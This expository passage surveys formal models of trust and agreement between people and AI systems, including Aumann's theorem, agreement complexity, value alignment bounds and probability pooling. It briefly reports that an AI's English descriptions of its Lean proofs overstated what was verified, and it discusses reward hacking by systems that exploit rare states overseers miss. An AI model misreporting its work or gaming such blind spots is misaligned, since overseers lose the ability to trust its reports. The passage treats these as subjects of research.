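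When a task is frequent and mistakes do little harm, Alice can try both methods and keep the better one. Herrmann and colleagues simulated this with a standard learning algorithm and found that it settles on the right choice if payoffs don't vary too much. They acknowledge that trial and error is less useful as the stakes rise, which is when calculating in advance would be most valuable.

All these calculations treat the person and the AI as Bayesians who maximize expected utility. Herrmann and colleagues concede that this assumption rarely holds in practice, particularly for neural networks, which may have inconsistent preferences or behave differently in different contexts. They defend it because it gives people a standard to reason from, even if they must adjust for their own limits. They also argue that if delegating everything requires near-perfect alignment when both sides are rational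 and easy to understand, delegating to an opaque system can only be harder.

The second defence supports the negative result well. Alice's own preferences are consistent, so an AI with inconsistent preferences must differ from her somewhere, and the difference will show in some decision. The defence gives less support to the positive results. Alice could calculate that Bob was worth $23 because his beliefs and goals determined when he would open the box. If an AI's choices don't follow from stable beliefs and goals, she has to estimate its value from its record on similar tasks.

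### Trust between logical inductors

The agents in these theorems are also logically omniscient, so the theorems leave out one of the main reasons to consult an AI, which is that it may have thought longer about evidence everyone already has. Abram Demski's current research addresses this with logical inductors. MATS's page *Abram Demski* describes the project to research fellowship applicants. One inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, according to the page, and another represents progress in AI. The question is when the first should trust the second.

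Demski used to look for decision procedures that were trustworthy in as many situations as possible, which led to the work on updateless agents and tiling. He has since given that lower priority to model something closer to what happens at leading AI companies. The inductors in the new model update on what they learn in the ordinary way. His approach is to translate the results of Dorst and colleagues into this setting, use them as a criterion of trustworthiness, and test particular designs against it. He hopes this will also clarify how people should give an AI feedback on moral questions when they are unsure of the answers themselves.

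In 2026 Demski was doing much of this work with Anson Berns and with AI systems, mainly Claude Opus 4.8. Berns concentrated on negative results and Demski on positive ones. They had the AI write its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Demski studied the informal proofs as he would a mathematics paper, but at that stage he wasn't reading the Lean proofs or even the formal statements of the theorems. Instead, he questioned the AI about whether they matched its English claims. Several times he found a big gap between what the AI claimed and what Lean had verified, and he expected there were more.

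A proof that Lean accepts establishes the theorem as written in Lean. But the theorem may be weaker than its English summary, or include an extra assumption that makes it easy to prove. Lean also can't determine whether a model of trust resembles real people and AI systems. Demski considers human judgement the bottleneck, and has been slowly rewriting the results in his own words to make sure he understands them. Meanwhile, he has published the conversations and notes for others to build on, with a warning that they may contain errors.

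Demski also lists gaps in the theory. It assumes agents follow causal decision theory and doesn't account for the arguments for updateless choice, so an agent might still want to rewrite itself before a problem like counterfactual mugging. The theory also doesn't deal with self-fulfilling prophecies. If an AI predicts that a bank will fail and its customers believe it, the prediction may come true because the AI made it. In such cases, a record of accurate forecasts would be a poor reason to trust the AI. The theory covers what an AI should be trained to do, but not whether training will produce an AI that does it.

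## When Bayesian agents must agree, and what agreement costs

Two agents often each have evidence the other lacks, so neither can simply defer. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that such agents can't knowingly go on disagreeing if they started from the same prior. Later work showed that they can reach approximate agreement in a conversation whose length doesn't depend on how much they know. But both results assume a common prior, which a person and a machine may not have. Agents may also agree without having used most of their evidence.

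### Common knowledge and Aumann's theorem

A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) gives the example of two people who are both present at an event and see each other there.

Aumann's model starts with a set of possible states of the world. For each agent, it sorts these states into groups, and the agent learns only which group contains the true state. The agent therefore can't tell apart states in the same group. Let C be the set of all states that can be reached from the true state in a series of steps, where each step connects two states that at least one agent can't tell apart. Different steps can involve different agents. A claim is common knowledge if it is true in every state in C.

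By Aumann's theorem, if two agents have the same prior and their credences in A are common knowledge, those credences are equal. The proof is short. C consists of whole groups of Alice's, $G_1$, $G_2$ and so on. If it is common knowledge that her credence in A is $q$, then it would be $q$ in every one of these groups, so

$$P(A \text{ and } C) = \sum_j P(A \text{ and } G_j) = \sum_j q\,P(G_j) = q\,P(C)$$

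Her credence therefore equals $P(A \mid C)$. C also consists of whole groups of Bob's, and he shares her prior $P$, so his credence equals $P(A \mid C)$ too.

Two agents can disagree even when each knows the other's credence. Suppose there are four equally likely states, the true state is 1, and A is true in states 1 and 4. Alice can't tell 1 from 2 or 3 from 4, and Bob can only tell whether the state is 4. Alice's credence in A is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's. But Bob thinks the state might be 3. In state 3, Alice couldn't rule out state 4, where Bob would be certain of A, so she wouldn't know his credence. Their disagreement is possible because Bob doesn't know that Alice knows his credence.

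Common knowledge is hard to achieve. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses pointed out in 1990 that agents can acquire it only simultaneously, which is impossible for two computers whose messages take an unpredictable time to arrive. But Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed in 1989 that credences must still be close if they are nearly common knowledge, and *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) extends results of this kind beyond countable sets of states. A less noticed problem is that the standard model assumes logical omniscience, which makes every logical truth common knowledge. The dissertation *Uncommon Knowledge* devotes a chapter to what this means for Aumann's theorem.

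### Agreeing by conversation

Aumann expected that agents who kept telling each other their credences would end up with the same one. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved this in 1982 for any finite number of states, as they recall in *Rational Dialogues* (2023).

Suppose a parcel is equally likely to be in any of nine bays, and Alice and Bob want to know whether it is in bay 3 or 4. Alice can tell only whether it is in bays 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Bob can tell only whether it is in bays 1–4, 5–8 or 9. Each knows which groups of bays the other can tell apart. The parcel is actually in bay 1.

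1. Alice knows that the parcel is in bays 1–3, so she announces 1/3. She would have announced the same for bays 4–6, and 0 for bays 7–9, so Bob learns only that it isn't in the last three.
2. Bob knows that it is in bays 1–4, two of which count, so he announces 1/2.
3. Alice announces 1/3 again. If the parcel had been in bay 4, Bob's answer would have ruled out bays 5 and 6 for her, and she would have announced 1.
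4. Bob can now rule out bay 4, and announces 1/3.

Alice's second announcement changes Bob's mind, even though it sounds stubborn. He learns from the fact that his answer didn't change hers.

If Alice and Bob had shared everything they knew, they would also have arrived at 1/3. But agreeing on a credence doesn't always give the same result as sharing all the evidence. In an example from a review of the 1982 paper *We Can't Disagree Forever*, two people each roll a fair die in secret. Whatever they rolled, each has credence 1/6 that the results match, and this is common knowledge. They can exchange credences forever without learning anything, although comparing the dice would settle the question. Cases like this are rare, in the sense that slightly loading the dice removes them. If each die lands on its six numbers with slightly different probabilities, between 16.4% and 17.0%, each person's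 credence reveals their roll, provided they report it precisely enough to tell 16.4% from 16.5%.

In other cases, agents can agree from the start and still gain from talking. Suppose a coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Somebody tosses it twice, and Abigail and Benjamin each see one toss, chosen at random, without knowing which the other saw. If both see heads, each has credence 0.9 that the coin favours heads. When Abigail announces this, Benjamin's credence rises to about 0.94, because she may have seen the other toss. If they then told each other which toss they saw, they would both end up at 0.9 for the same toss and nearly 0.99 for different tosses. Two AI systems that reach the same conclusion may likewise have read the same document or two independent ones, and we can't tell which from their credences alone.

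An observer who sees only the credences two agents announce, and doesn't know what evidence they had, can almost never conclude that one of them is irrational, even after a long disagreement. *Rational Dialogues* proves that almost any finite exchange of credences could be the start of a conversation between two perfect Bayesians with a common prior. For example, both could announce 1/4 twice and then both jump to 3/4. One could also keep announcing 3/4 while the other answers 1/4 for any finite number of rounds before moving to 3/4. The only exception is that if one agent announces a credence of 0 or 1, the other must agree at once.

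### How long it takes

In 2005 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, asked how many messages Bayesians need. Alice and Bob estimate a quantity between 0 and 1, and take turns to announce what they currently expect it to be. Aaronson proved that about

$$\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon^2}$$

messages are enough for them to agree to within $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1, that is about 1,000 messages, whether each of them knows ten facts or ten million.

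One way to see why is to follow the errors. Suppose Alice announces $a$, and Bob takes this and all his own evidence into account and replies $b$. If $x$ is the true value and $E$ is an average over their common prior, then

$$E(a - x)^2 = E(b - x)^2 + E(a - b)^2$$

Bob's reply therefore has a smaller average squared error than Alice's announcement, and the improvement is exactly the average squared gap between them. If the two differ by more than $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at least $\delta$, the improvement is at least $\delta\varepsilon^2$. The error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so this can happen at most $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ times, regardless of the number of states.

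The agents don't need to announce exact numbers, because two-bit messages give a bound of the same order. But Aaronson found cases where taking turns to announce expectations requires nearly $1/\varepsilon^2$ bits and a different protocol needs fewer.

In Aaronson's example, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice replies that she thinks it is 90%. If they are Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. It might be 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows, but she can't expect him to meet her halfway. Real conversations don't follow this pattern. A designer can check whether agents follow it more reliably over many conversations than from a single transcript. If the common prior matches how often things really happen, Bob's replies should average 90% across the conversations in which Alice says 90%.

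Besides exchanging messages, the agents have to work out what to say. An agent with limited computing power can estimate its expectation by sampling possible states, but a small error may change the message it sends. In Aaronson's solution, the agents add a little random noise to their messages to hide such errors. They can then imitate perfect Bayesians so well that nobody given the transcript and the agents' evidence could tell the difference. The computation needed doesn't depend on how much the agents know, but it is exponential in $1/(\delta^3\varepsilon^6)$, and Aaronson concedes that it isn't practical. A later calculation for a similar procedure, with two agents who share a prior and need only a 50% chance of agreeing to within 1/2, gave a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits. That figure is an upper limit for one procedure, and a better procedure might need far fewer steps.

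### Should agents share a prior?

Aaronson expected to find that honest people disagree because agreement takes too long. He found that it requires only a modest number of messages, and concluded that attention should return to the common prior.

Assuming a common prior rules out many everyday explanations of disagreement, because agents who share one also share probabilities for every way of reading an ambiguous sentence and every way of weighing a piece of evidence. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1968 that rational people should have a common prior, because people who had always received exactly the same information would have no rational basis for different credences. Aumann thought his theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree. He didn't find that conclusive, because they may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning.

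The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted by Econlib (2015), call an opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". According to Aaronson, they defend the common prior by arguing that if two people's priors differ, something must have caused the difference, such as their schools or friends. Before that, the two people had the same prior, and they have since only learned different things. Taken to its limit, the argument leaves only genes to explain differing priors, and it is hard to put much confidence in an opinion if you know you would hold the opposite one with different genes.

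The argument wrongly treats every influence on people's credences as evidence. The imaginary drug LSQ makes people confident that they can fly, but someone who takes it hasn't learned anything about flying. If a school changed its pupils' credences in the same way, the pupils did not reach their present credences by conditionalizing from the earlier prior, and Aumann's theorem no longer applies to them. The argument about genes gives people a reason to be less sure of their priors, but it doesn't determine which prior they should all adopt instead, and subjective Bayesians deny that there is any such prior.

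The origin of a prior is easier to identify in machines. Copies of one AI system share a prior because they run the same program, but systems from different companies may not. Nayebi (2025) argues in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* that we shouldn't assume a person and an AI share a prior either. Even two agents that both use a principled choice like Solomonoff's prior can start with different priors, because it depends on the programming language used to define it. If translating between their languages takes a 100-bit program, the weights they give the same hypothesis can differ by a factor of up to $2^{100}$.

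A designer who builds a team of agents has a practical reason to give them the same prior. Suppose two of them have credences of 0.6 and 0.4 in some claim only because their priors differ, and neither changes its credence on learning the other's. A stranger can buy a ticket that pays one dollar if the claim is true from the second agent for 40 cents, and sell an identical ticket to the first for 60 cents. Each agent considers its own trade fair, but the team loses 20 cents whether or not the claim is true.

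Some agreement results need less than a common prior. Ziv Hellman showed in 2013 that if two agents' priors are nearly the same, any credences that are common knowledge must be nearly equal. *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (Yang and Brandenburger, 2026) derives an agreement theorem without a common prior, from families of conditional probabilities linked by a chain rule.

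### Agreeing on values without a common prior

Nayebi studied how much conversation people and AI systems need to agree about what is desirable. The latest version of this work, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), considers $N$ agents and $M$ objectives, such as honesty or privacy. Each objective gives each of $D$ possible states a score between 0 and 1. The agents may start with different priors but must end up expecting nearly the same score for every objective. They are honest and cooperative, can compute without limit, and have common knowledge of which states each of them can tell apart.

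The agents first exchange messages that narrow down the states each considers possible, until their credences could all have come from one common prior. Then they proceed as Aaronson's agents do. Apart from a constant factor, the number of messages is at most

$$MN^2D + \frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

The first term arises because the agents start without a common prior. In the worst case, each of the $N$ agents has to narrow its possibilities up to $D$ times, and each narrowing takes about $N$ messages. Unlike Aaronson's bound, which doesn't depend on the number of states, this term grows in proportion to it. A situation with 20 yes-or-no features has about a million states, and one with 30 has about a billion.

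Nayebi also proved lower bounds. For some objectives and priors, any method of communication needs at least about $MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits. The number of states, $D$, appears only in a bound for a narrower class of methods, in which the agents construct a common prior by a particular procedure and no single bit can change the odds between two states by more than a fixed factor. These methods need at least about $MN^2(D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon))$ bits, where $\nu$ measures how far apart the priors are. A method outside this class might therefore not need more bits as $D$ grows.

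Nayebi concludes from the general bound that encoding "all human values" is intractable. But the formula gives about 66,000 bits, or 8 kilobytes, before the constant factor, for 100 objectives, ten agents and a tolerance of 0.01. The number of bits becomes impractical only if the number of objectives is astronomical, for instance if every possible state needs its own objective. The bound also describes the worst case, and real values probably overlap enough that agreeing on one helps agents agree on the next.

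The results for agents with limited computing power are more worrying. Suppose two agents' priors differ only slightly, because of one very improbable state. If the agents learn about each other's priors by sampling, they may need about $e^D$ samples to notice the difference, where $D$ is the number of states. For 50 states, that is around $5 \times 10^{21}$ samples. If the improbable state is a catastrophe, the agents will appear to agree while disagreeing about the case that matters most. Nayebi infers that reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, is inevitable in large state spaces. The theorem shows only that sampling will miss some rare states. Whether a system goes on to exploit them depends on how it was trained and what it can do.

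In a June 2026 talk, Nayebi recommended choosing a small set of objectives to agree on and concentrating oversight on the states most important for safety. The second recommendation follows directly from the sampling result. Both rest on the principle that people should avoid in practice whatever is already inefficient for ideal agents. This is sensible when the inefficiency arises in ordinary cases, but a worst-case bound may have little bearing on the cases people meet in practice.

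### Calibration instead of a prior

In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) drop both the common prior and the assumption that the agents are Bayesians. In their main example, a doctor and a predictive model assess a new patient every day. The model has learned from far more patients, but the doctor can observe things that aren't in the data, such as how a patient reacts to touch. The doctor and the model take turns announcing a probability until their probabilities are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, and later they both see the outcome.

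The only requirement is a form of calibration. For example, on the days when the doctor has just said 30% and the model replies 50%, the outcome must occur half the time. This must hold, at least approximately, for every pair of numbers in every round, and the doctor's replies to the model must meet the same standard. A Bayesian with a correct prior meets this requirement automatically, but an agent can meet it without having a prior.

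Calibration is enough because the argument about errors relied only on calibration. If the model's replies are right on average for each pair of numbers, their average squared error is again lower than that of the doctor's announcements by the average squared gap between the two. Collina and colleagues therefore get the same bound as Aaronson. On all but a fraction $\delta$ of days, the doctor and the model agree within $1/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ rounds, and the prediction they agree on is more accurate overall than either's first prediction.

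In another version, the doctor doesn't have to state probabilities. Each party names only the treatment it considers best, and they stop when each thinks the other's choice is nearly as good as its own. This takes at most $1/(\varepsilon\delta)$ rounds, regardless of the number of possible outcomes. When both tolerances are 0.1, the limit is 100 rounds instead of 1,000. The method also extends to larger groups, where it is enough for one member to be calibrated with each of the others.

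Unlike Aaronson's simulation, this is practical for the machine, because Collina and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that turns any predictive model into a partner that meets the condition, whoever it talks to. But the theorem needs both sides to be calibrated, and no algorithm can make a doctor calibrated. The guarantee also covers long series of cases whose outcomes both parties eventually see. It doesn't cover a decision that arises only once, or whose result nobody can check, unless the parties are Bayesians with a correct common prior.

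### Agreement and good decisions

Two parties can become more accurate than either was at the start and still fall far short of what their combined evidence supports, as the two dice show. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025), a sequel to the work on doctors and models, adds a condition to address this. Roughly, whenever the combined evidence would improve a prediction, one party's evidence alone must already improve it a little. The dice don't meet this condition because each roll is useless without the other.

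In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) question whether agents should aim for agreement. In their model, Alice and Bob make different observations and exchange messages, and then somebody chooses an action that rewards them all equally. They construct cases where Alice and Bob agree on the best action before communicating, yet earn very little. If ten bits of well-chosen communication would lead to perfect decisions, agents who stop as soon as they agree may earn only about 1/32 of the maximum reward. Agents could keep talking until their agreement is certain to last, but this can take a number of rounds proportional to the number of possible observations. Stating an observation directly would take only about the logarithm of that number in bits.

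Their alternative is to design the conversation around the decision. This is hard because, even when one bit is enough, there are exponentially many ways to choose what that bit means. Bedaywi and colleagues' algorithm first sorts each agent's observations into a small number of classes, so that replacing the observations with their classes hardly changes the result of any short conversation. It then searches for a good conversation about the classes. If some protocol achieves a certain reward with $k$ bits, the algorithm finds, in a reasonable time, one that achieves nearly the same reward. The number of bits this protocol uses is exponential in $k$ but doesn't depend on how many observations are possible. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can avoid this exponential growth in general. The method is therefore much more attractive when a few bits are enough than when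 the agents need a long discussion.

It also brings back some of the assumptions that Collina and colleagues had removed. The agents must want the same thing, and the designer must know how likely every combination of observations is, which amounts to knowing a correct common prior. That may be realistic for a swarm of drones built by one company, or for a single agent deciding which findings to keep in limited memory for its later self. For a doctor and a diagnostic model, somebody would first have to estimate those probabilities from past cases. Designers who let language models debate until they agree have a more basic problem. Agreement is the wrong stopping rule, because the models may agree before either has mentioned the evidence that would change the decision.

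## Combining several agents' probabilities into one

Bayesian agents can often talk until they agree, but a team sometimes has to act while its members still disagree. Its designer then needs a pooling rule, a function that turns the members' probabilities into one set for the team. Arithmetic averaging conflicts with conditionalization, and a team that uses it can accept bets that together guarantee a loss, even if every member is a perfect Bayesian. Geometric averaging avoids this problem, but it sometimes gives the team a different credence from the one every member holds. No rule that uses only the members' credences is right in every case, because you can't tell from credences how much of the evidence behind them is shared.

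### Three ways to pool

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, compare three rules. Linear pooling is a weighted average. The group's credence in a claim $A$ is

$$P(A) = w_1P_1(A) + \dots + w_nP_n(A)$$

where $P_i$ gives the credences of agent $i$, and the weights $w_i$ are not negative and sum to 1.

Geometric pooling works on a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true. For each possibility $\omega$, it raises the agents' probabilities to the power of their weights, which again sum to 1, and multiplies them:

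$$P(\omega) = c\,P_1(\omega)^{w_1} \cdots P_n(\omega)^{w_n}$$

The constant $c$ makes the results sum to 1. Multiplicative pooling drops the weights and adds a fixed function $P_0$, which the designer chooses to correct for what the agents believed at the start:

$$P(\omega) = c\,P_0(\omega)\,P_1(\omega) \cdots P_n(\omega)$$

Suppose two agents with equal weights have credences of 0.9 and 0.5 in a claim. Linear pooling gives 0.70. Geometric pooling takes the square root of 0.9 × 0.5 for the claim, which is 0.671, and the square root of 0.1 × 0.5 for its negation, which is 0.224. Scaled to sum to 1, these become 0.75 and 0.25. The calculation is easier in odds. The agents' odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, and the geometric mean of 9 and 1 is 3, so the pooled odds are 3 to 1. Multiplicative pooling with a uniform $P_0$ multiplies the odds, which gives 9 to 1, or 0.9, so the agent at 0.5 has no effect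 on the result.

Under geometric and multiplicative pooling, any agent with positive weight can veto a possibility by giving it a probability of 0. One agent's badly chosen prior could therefore make the whole team rule out the truth. If every possibility gets a 0 from at least one such agent, these rules give no answer.

### Pooling before or after the evidence arrives

Now suppose both agents receive evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, which triples their odds. If the team pools linearly and then updates, its credence goes from 0.70 to 0.875. If the agents update first, their credences become 0.964 and 0.75, which average about 0.857. Geometric pooling gives 0.90 in either order, because the pooled odds of 3 triple to 9, and the agents' updated odds of 27 and 3 also have a geometric mean of 9.

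A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if this order never matters for evidence that all the agents receive and interpret alike. Madansky proposed the condition in 1964. Geometric pooling meets it because updating multiplies each agent's probability for $\omega$ by the same number $L(\omega)$, the likelihood of the evidence if $\omega$ is true. The pool then contains the factor

$$L(\omega)^{w_1 + \dots + w_n} = L(\omega)$$

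which is what updating the pool directly would have produced. If a rule isn't externally Bayesian, Dietrich and List point out, someone who controls when the evidence comes out can influence the group's conclusion.

*Groupthink* (Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak, 2014) turns the problem into a Dutch book against a company's board. Half the board gives an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory a 1/3 chance, and the other half gives the reverse. Every member considers the two factories independent, and the board bets according to its members' average credences. A stockbroker offers the board a ticket for \$20,000 that pays \$37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Every member gives that a probability of 5/9, so the board values the ticket at about \$20,600 and buys it.

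A year later the anvil factory fails, so the ticket will pay only if balloons succeed. The stockbroker then offers the board an \$18,000 ticket that pays \$37,000 if balloons fail. The members' credences that balloons will fail are 1/3 and 2/3, which average to 1/2, so the board buys again. It has spent \$38,000 and will receive \$37,000 whatever happens. Had the anvil factory succeeded, the stockbroker would have sold the board a ticket on balloons succeeding, with the same result. The plan would have worked even if she had announced it in advance.

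The board's mistake was to keep the weights equal. Before the anvil factory failed, the board's average credence was 2/9 that both factories would fail and 1/2 that the anvil factory would. Conditionalizing on the anvil factory's failure should have made its credence that the balloon factory would fail 4/9, and the second ticket would have looked too expensive. Averaging gives this answer if the members who expected the anvil factory to fail now get twice the weight of the others, because they had given that event twice the probability. But adjusting the weights this way requires a record of the members' earlier credences as well as their current ones.

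### What no rule can do

Linear pooling is convenient because the group's credence in a claim depends only on the members' credences in that claim. A team can therefore settle one question at a time, and nobody can change its answer to one question by adding others to the list. Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that, when there are more than two possibilities, any rule with this property that also preserves complete agreement must be linear. Dietrich and List argue that linear pooling can be defended as a fair procedure but not as a way of tracking the evidence.

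The theorem also requires each agent to have the same weight on every claim, which is awkward for a team of specialists. Suppose one agent gives three possibilities probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If the designer trusts only the first agent about the first possibility and only the second agent about the third, the group's probabilities for those two possibilities are 0.6 and 0.5, which sum to more than 1. Rounding also causes problems. According to a 2012 result by Bradley and Wagner, if all credences, including the group's, have to be multiples of 0.1, then under certain conditions the only rules that treat claims separately and preserve agreement are those that copy a single member.

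Since linear pooling conflicts with conditionalization unless one agent has all the weight, a team that conditionalizes has to give up treating claims separately. Russell and colleagues asked what else it has to give up. They proved that no rule meets all four of these conditions:

- Conditionalizing and pooling give the same result in either order.
- Swapping two agents' credences makes no difference.
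- The rule treats all possibilities alike.
- If every agent has the same credence in a claim, so does the group.

The proof needs only two agents and three possibilities:

| | Possibility 1 | Possibility 2 | Possibility 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1/7 | 4/7 | 2/7 |
| Agent 2 | 4/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 |
| Group | 5/14 | 5/14 | 2/7 |

Both agents give possibility 3 a credence of 2/7, so the group must too. Swapping the agents has the same effect as swapping possibilities 1 and 2, so the group must give each of those 5/14. Now everyone learns that possibility 1 is false. One agent's credences in possibilities 2 and 3 become 2/3 and 1/3, and the other's become 1/3 and 2/3. By the same reasoning as before, the group must now give each possibility 1/2. But conditionalizing the group's earlier credences on the new information gives 5/9 and 4/9. Russell and colleagues also proved that, for a group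 of exactly two agents, the conflict remains even without the condition about treating possibilities alike.

Equal-weight geometric pooling gives up the last condition. In the board example, the geometric mean of the two camps' probabilities is 2/9 for each of the four combinations of success and failure, which becomes 1/4 when rescaled so that the four sum to 1. The board's credence that exactly one factory will succeed is therefore 1/2, although every member's is 5/9. As a result, the board refuses the stockbroker's first ticket, which every member wanted to buy, and avoids the sure loss.

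Overruling the members makes some sense here, because they agree on 5/9 for opposite reasons. One camp expects anvils to beat balloons, and the other expects the reverse. Once these opinions cancel out, the group has little reason to expect the factories to have different fates. If the members had all reached 5/9 because they knew of some rivalry between the two markets, the group would have kept the figure, since geometric pooling always preserves the members' probabilities when they agree on every possibility.

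Some philosophers also think pooling rules should preserve independence, so that if every agent treats two claims as independent, the group does too. No linear, geometric or multiplicative rule does this in general, unless it adopts one agent's probabilities. Russell and colleagues doubt that this matters, because an agent's probabilities can make two claims independent by coincidence, which a group has no reason to preserve. For example, if a die is fair, whether the roll is even is independent of whether it is a multiple of three. Someone who thinks the die is loaded might also have probabilities that happen to make these independent.

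(When the inputs are yes-or-no judgments instead of probabilities, similar conditions are much more damaging. According to *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, the kinds of axioms that lead to linear pooling for probabilities lead to dictatorship for judgments.)

### Shared and private evidence

External Bayesianity concerns evidence that everyone receives. If agents have separate evidence, even keeping a credence they all share can be a mistake. Suppose the warehouse robot has two monitoring programs, each of which starts with credence 0.1 that the distance sensor is faulty. Each program sees one absurd reading, which is 16 times more likely if the sensor is faulty, and raises its credence to 0.64. If they saw different readings, the team has two pieces of evidence and its credence should be about 0.97, but linear and geometric pooling both leave it at 0.64.

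Multiplicative pooling gets this right if the designer chooses $P_0$ properly. When all the agents start from the same prior $p$, the rule has to be

$$P(\omega) = c\,\frac{P_1(\omega) \cdots P_n(\omega)}{p(\omega)^{n-1}}$$

Each agent's credence already includes the prior, so the product counts the prior $n$ times, and the division removes the extra copies. For the two monitors, the odds are $(0.64/0.36)^2$ divided by $0.1/0.9$, or about 28 to 1, which gives a credence of 0.97. Surprisingly, if two agents start at 0.1 and separate evidence brings each to 0.5, the group's credence should be 0.9, although neither agent considers the claim more likely than not.

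But if both monitors saw the same reading, the right answer is 0.64. Multiplicative pooling still gives 0.97 because it counts that reading twice. The error grows with the number of monitors. If ten monitors all saw the same reading, the rule would put the odds of a fault at about 100 billion to 1.

Dietrich, in *A theory of Bayesian groups* (2019), proves that no pooling rule can handle both shared and private evidence, unless the evidence only rules possibilities out. Any geometric rule with positive weights can handle that kind of evidence, however many agents receive it. Suppose instead that the evidence makes some possibilities likelier than others, and all $n$ agents receive it. A correct rule must multiply the group's probabilities by $L(\omega)$ once if the evidence is shared, but once for each agent who updates, or $L(\omega)^n$ in total, if it is private. The agents' credences before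 and after are identical in the two cases, so a rule that uses only those credences must give the same answer in both.

The table summarizes the results for evidence of this kind, leaving out rules that copy a single agent.

| Condition | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats each claim separately | Yes | No | No |
| Preserves agreement on all credences | Yes | Yes | No |
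| Preserves agreement on a single claim | Yes | No | No |
| Updates correctly on shared evidence | No | Yes | No |
| Updates correctly on private evidence | No | No | Yes |

Real teams usually share some evidence but not all of it. Suppose both monitors see the same absurd reading, and then each sees a second one that the other doesn't. Each monitor's credence is now 0.966, but the team has seen three readings, so its credence should be 0.998. Geometric pooling gives 0.966, and multiplicative pooling gives 0.9999 because it counts the shared reading twice. The designer can correct the double counting by dividing by the monitors' credence after the shared reading, 0.64, instead of by their original prior. When different subsets of a larger team share different evidence, the correction is more complicated, and the designer has to know which agents saw which evidence.

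### Treating reports as evidence

Another approach, which Morris introduced in 1974, treats the agents' credences as data. A further Bayesian agent has its own prior and a model of how likely each combination of reported credences would be if the claim were true and if it were false. It then conditionalizes on the reports. Dietrich and List call this supra-Bayesian pooling.

Suppose this agent starts with credence 0.1 in a sensor fault and hears a credence of 0.64 from both monitors. It doesn't know whether they saw the same reading, and gives that a probability of 0.5. Since absurd readings have the same probabilities as before, 80% from a faulty sensor and 5% from a working one, the probability of hearing these two reports is

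- 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.72 if the sensor is faulty,
- 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05² = 0.026 if it is working.

The agent's credence in a fault rises to 0.75. This is closer to the 0.64 it would reach if it knew both monitors saw the same reading than to the 0.97 it would reach if it knew they saw separate ones, because two reports of an absurd reading from a working sensor are 20 times more likely if both monitors saw the same reading.

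This method handles shared evidence in a principled way, but it needs a very detailed model. If ten agents each report a multiple of 0.1, there are about 26 billion possible combinations of reports, and the further agent needs a probability for each of them under every hypothesis. Dietrich and List doubt that anyone could supply such a model or that a group could agree on one. A designer would have to simplify, for example by estimating from past cases how often the agents make the same mistakes.

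Dietrich also objects that the result is an outside planner's opinion and not the group's own. This objection matters for a jury or an expert panel, whose conclusions are supposed to come from its members, but much less for a designer who built the team to get good answers. If the designer also controls the agents' messages, an easier option is to have the agents report their evidence and what it supports separately from their priors. The team can then remove duplicate evidence before combining anything.

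### A neural network as a pool of sub-agents

Pooling might also describe the inside of a single system. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) models a network's output as the geometric pool of several sub-agents' probabilities. A language model's output, for example, is a probability for each possible next piece of text. Many networks calculate such probabilities by adding up scores and exponentiating the sums, so if several parts of a network contribute to the scores, their contributions combine by multiplication, as in geometric pooling.

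Each sub-agent in the model is a probability distribution that serves as both a prediction and a goal. The idea comes from active inference, a theory in neuroscience on which an agent expects the outcomes it wants and acts to bring them about. Lee and colleagues set a sub-agent's utility for an outcome $o$ equal to the logarithm of its own probability for it, $\log P_i(o)$. A sub-agent gains from joining the pool $P$ if

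$$\sum_o P(o)\log P_i(o) > \sum_o P_i(o)\log P_i(o)$$

The left side is the agent's expected utility under the pool's probabilities, and the right side is its expected utility under its own.

When there are only two outcomes and two sub-agents assign them different probabilities, pooling can't benefit one sub-agent without harming the other. Each prefers the outcome it considers likelier, and the pooled probability always falls between theirs. If their probabilities for the first outcome are 0.9 and 0.6, the pooled probability is about 0.79, so the second sub-agent gains and the first loses. If they favour different outcomes, both lose.

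With three or more outcomes, every sub-agent can gain. Suppose two sub-agents both consider a default outcome very likely, and each takes one alternative seriously that the other almost rules out:

| | Default | Alternative 1 | Alternative 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent 1 | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 |
| Sub-agent 2 | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.100 |
| Geometric pool | 0.978 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Linear pool | 0.899 | 0.0505 | 0.0505 |

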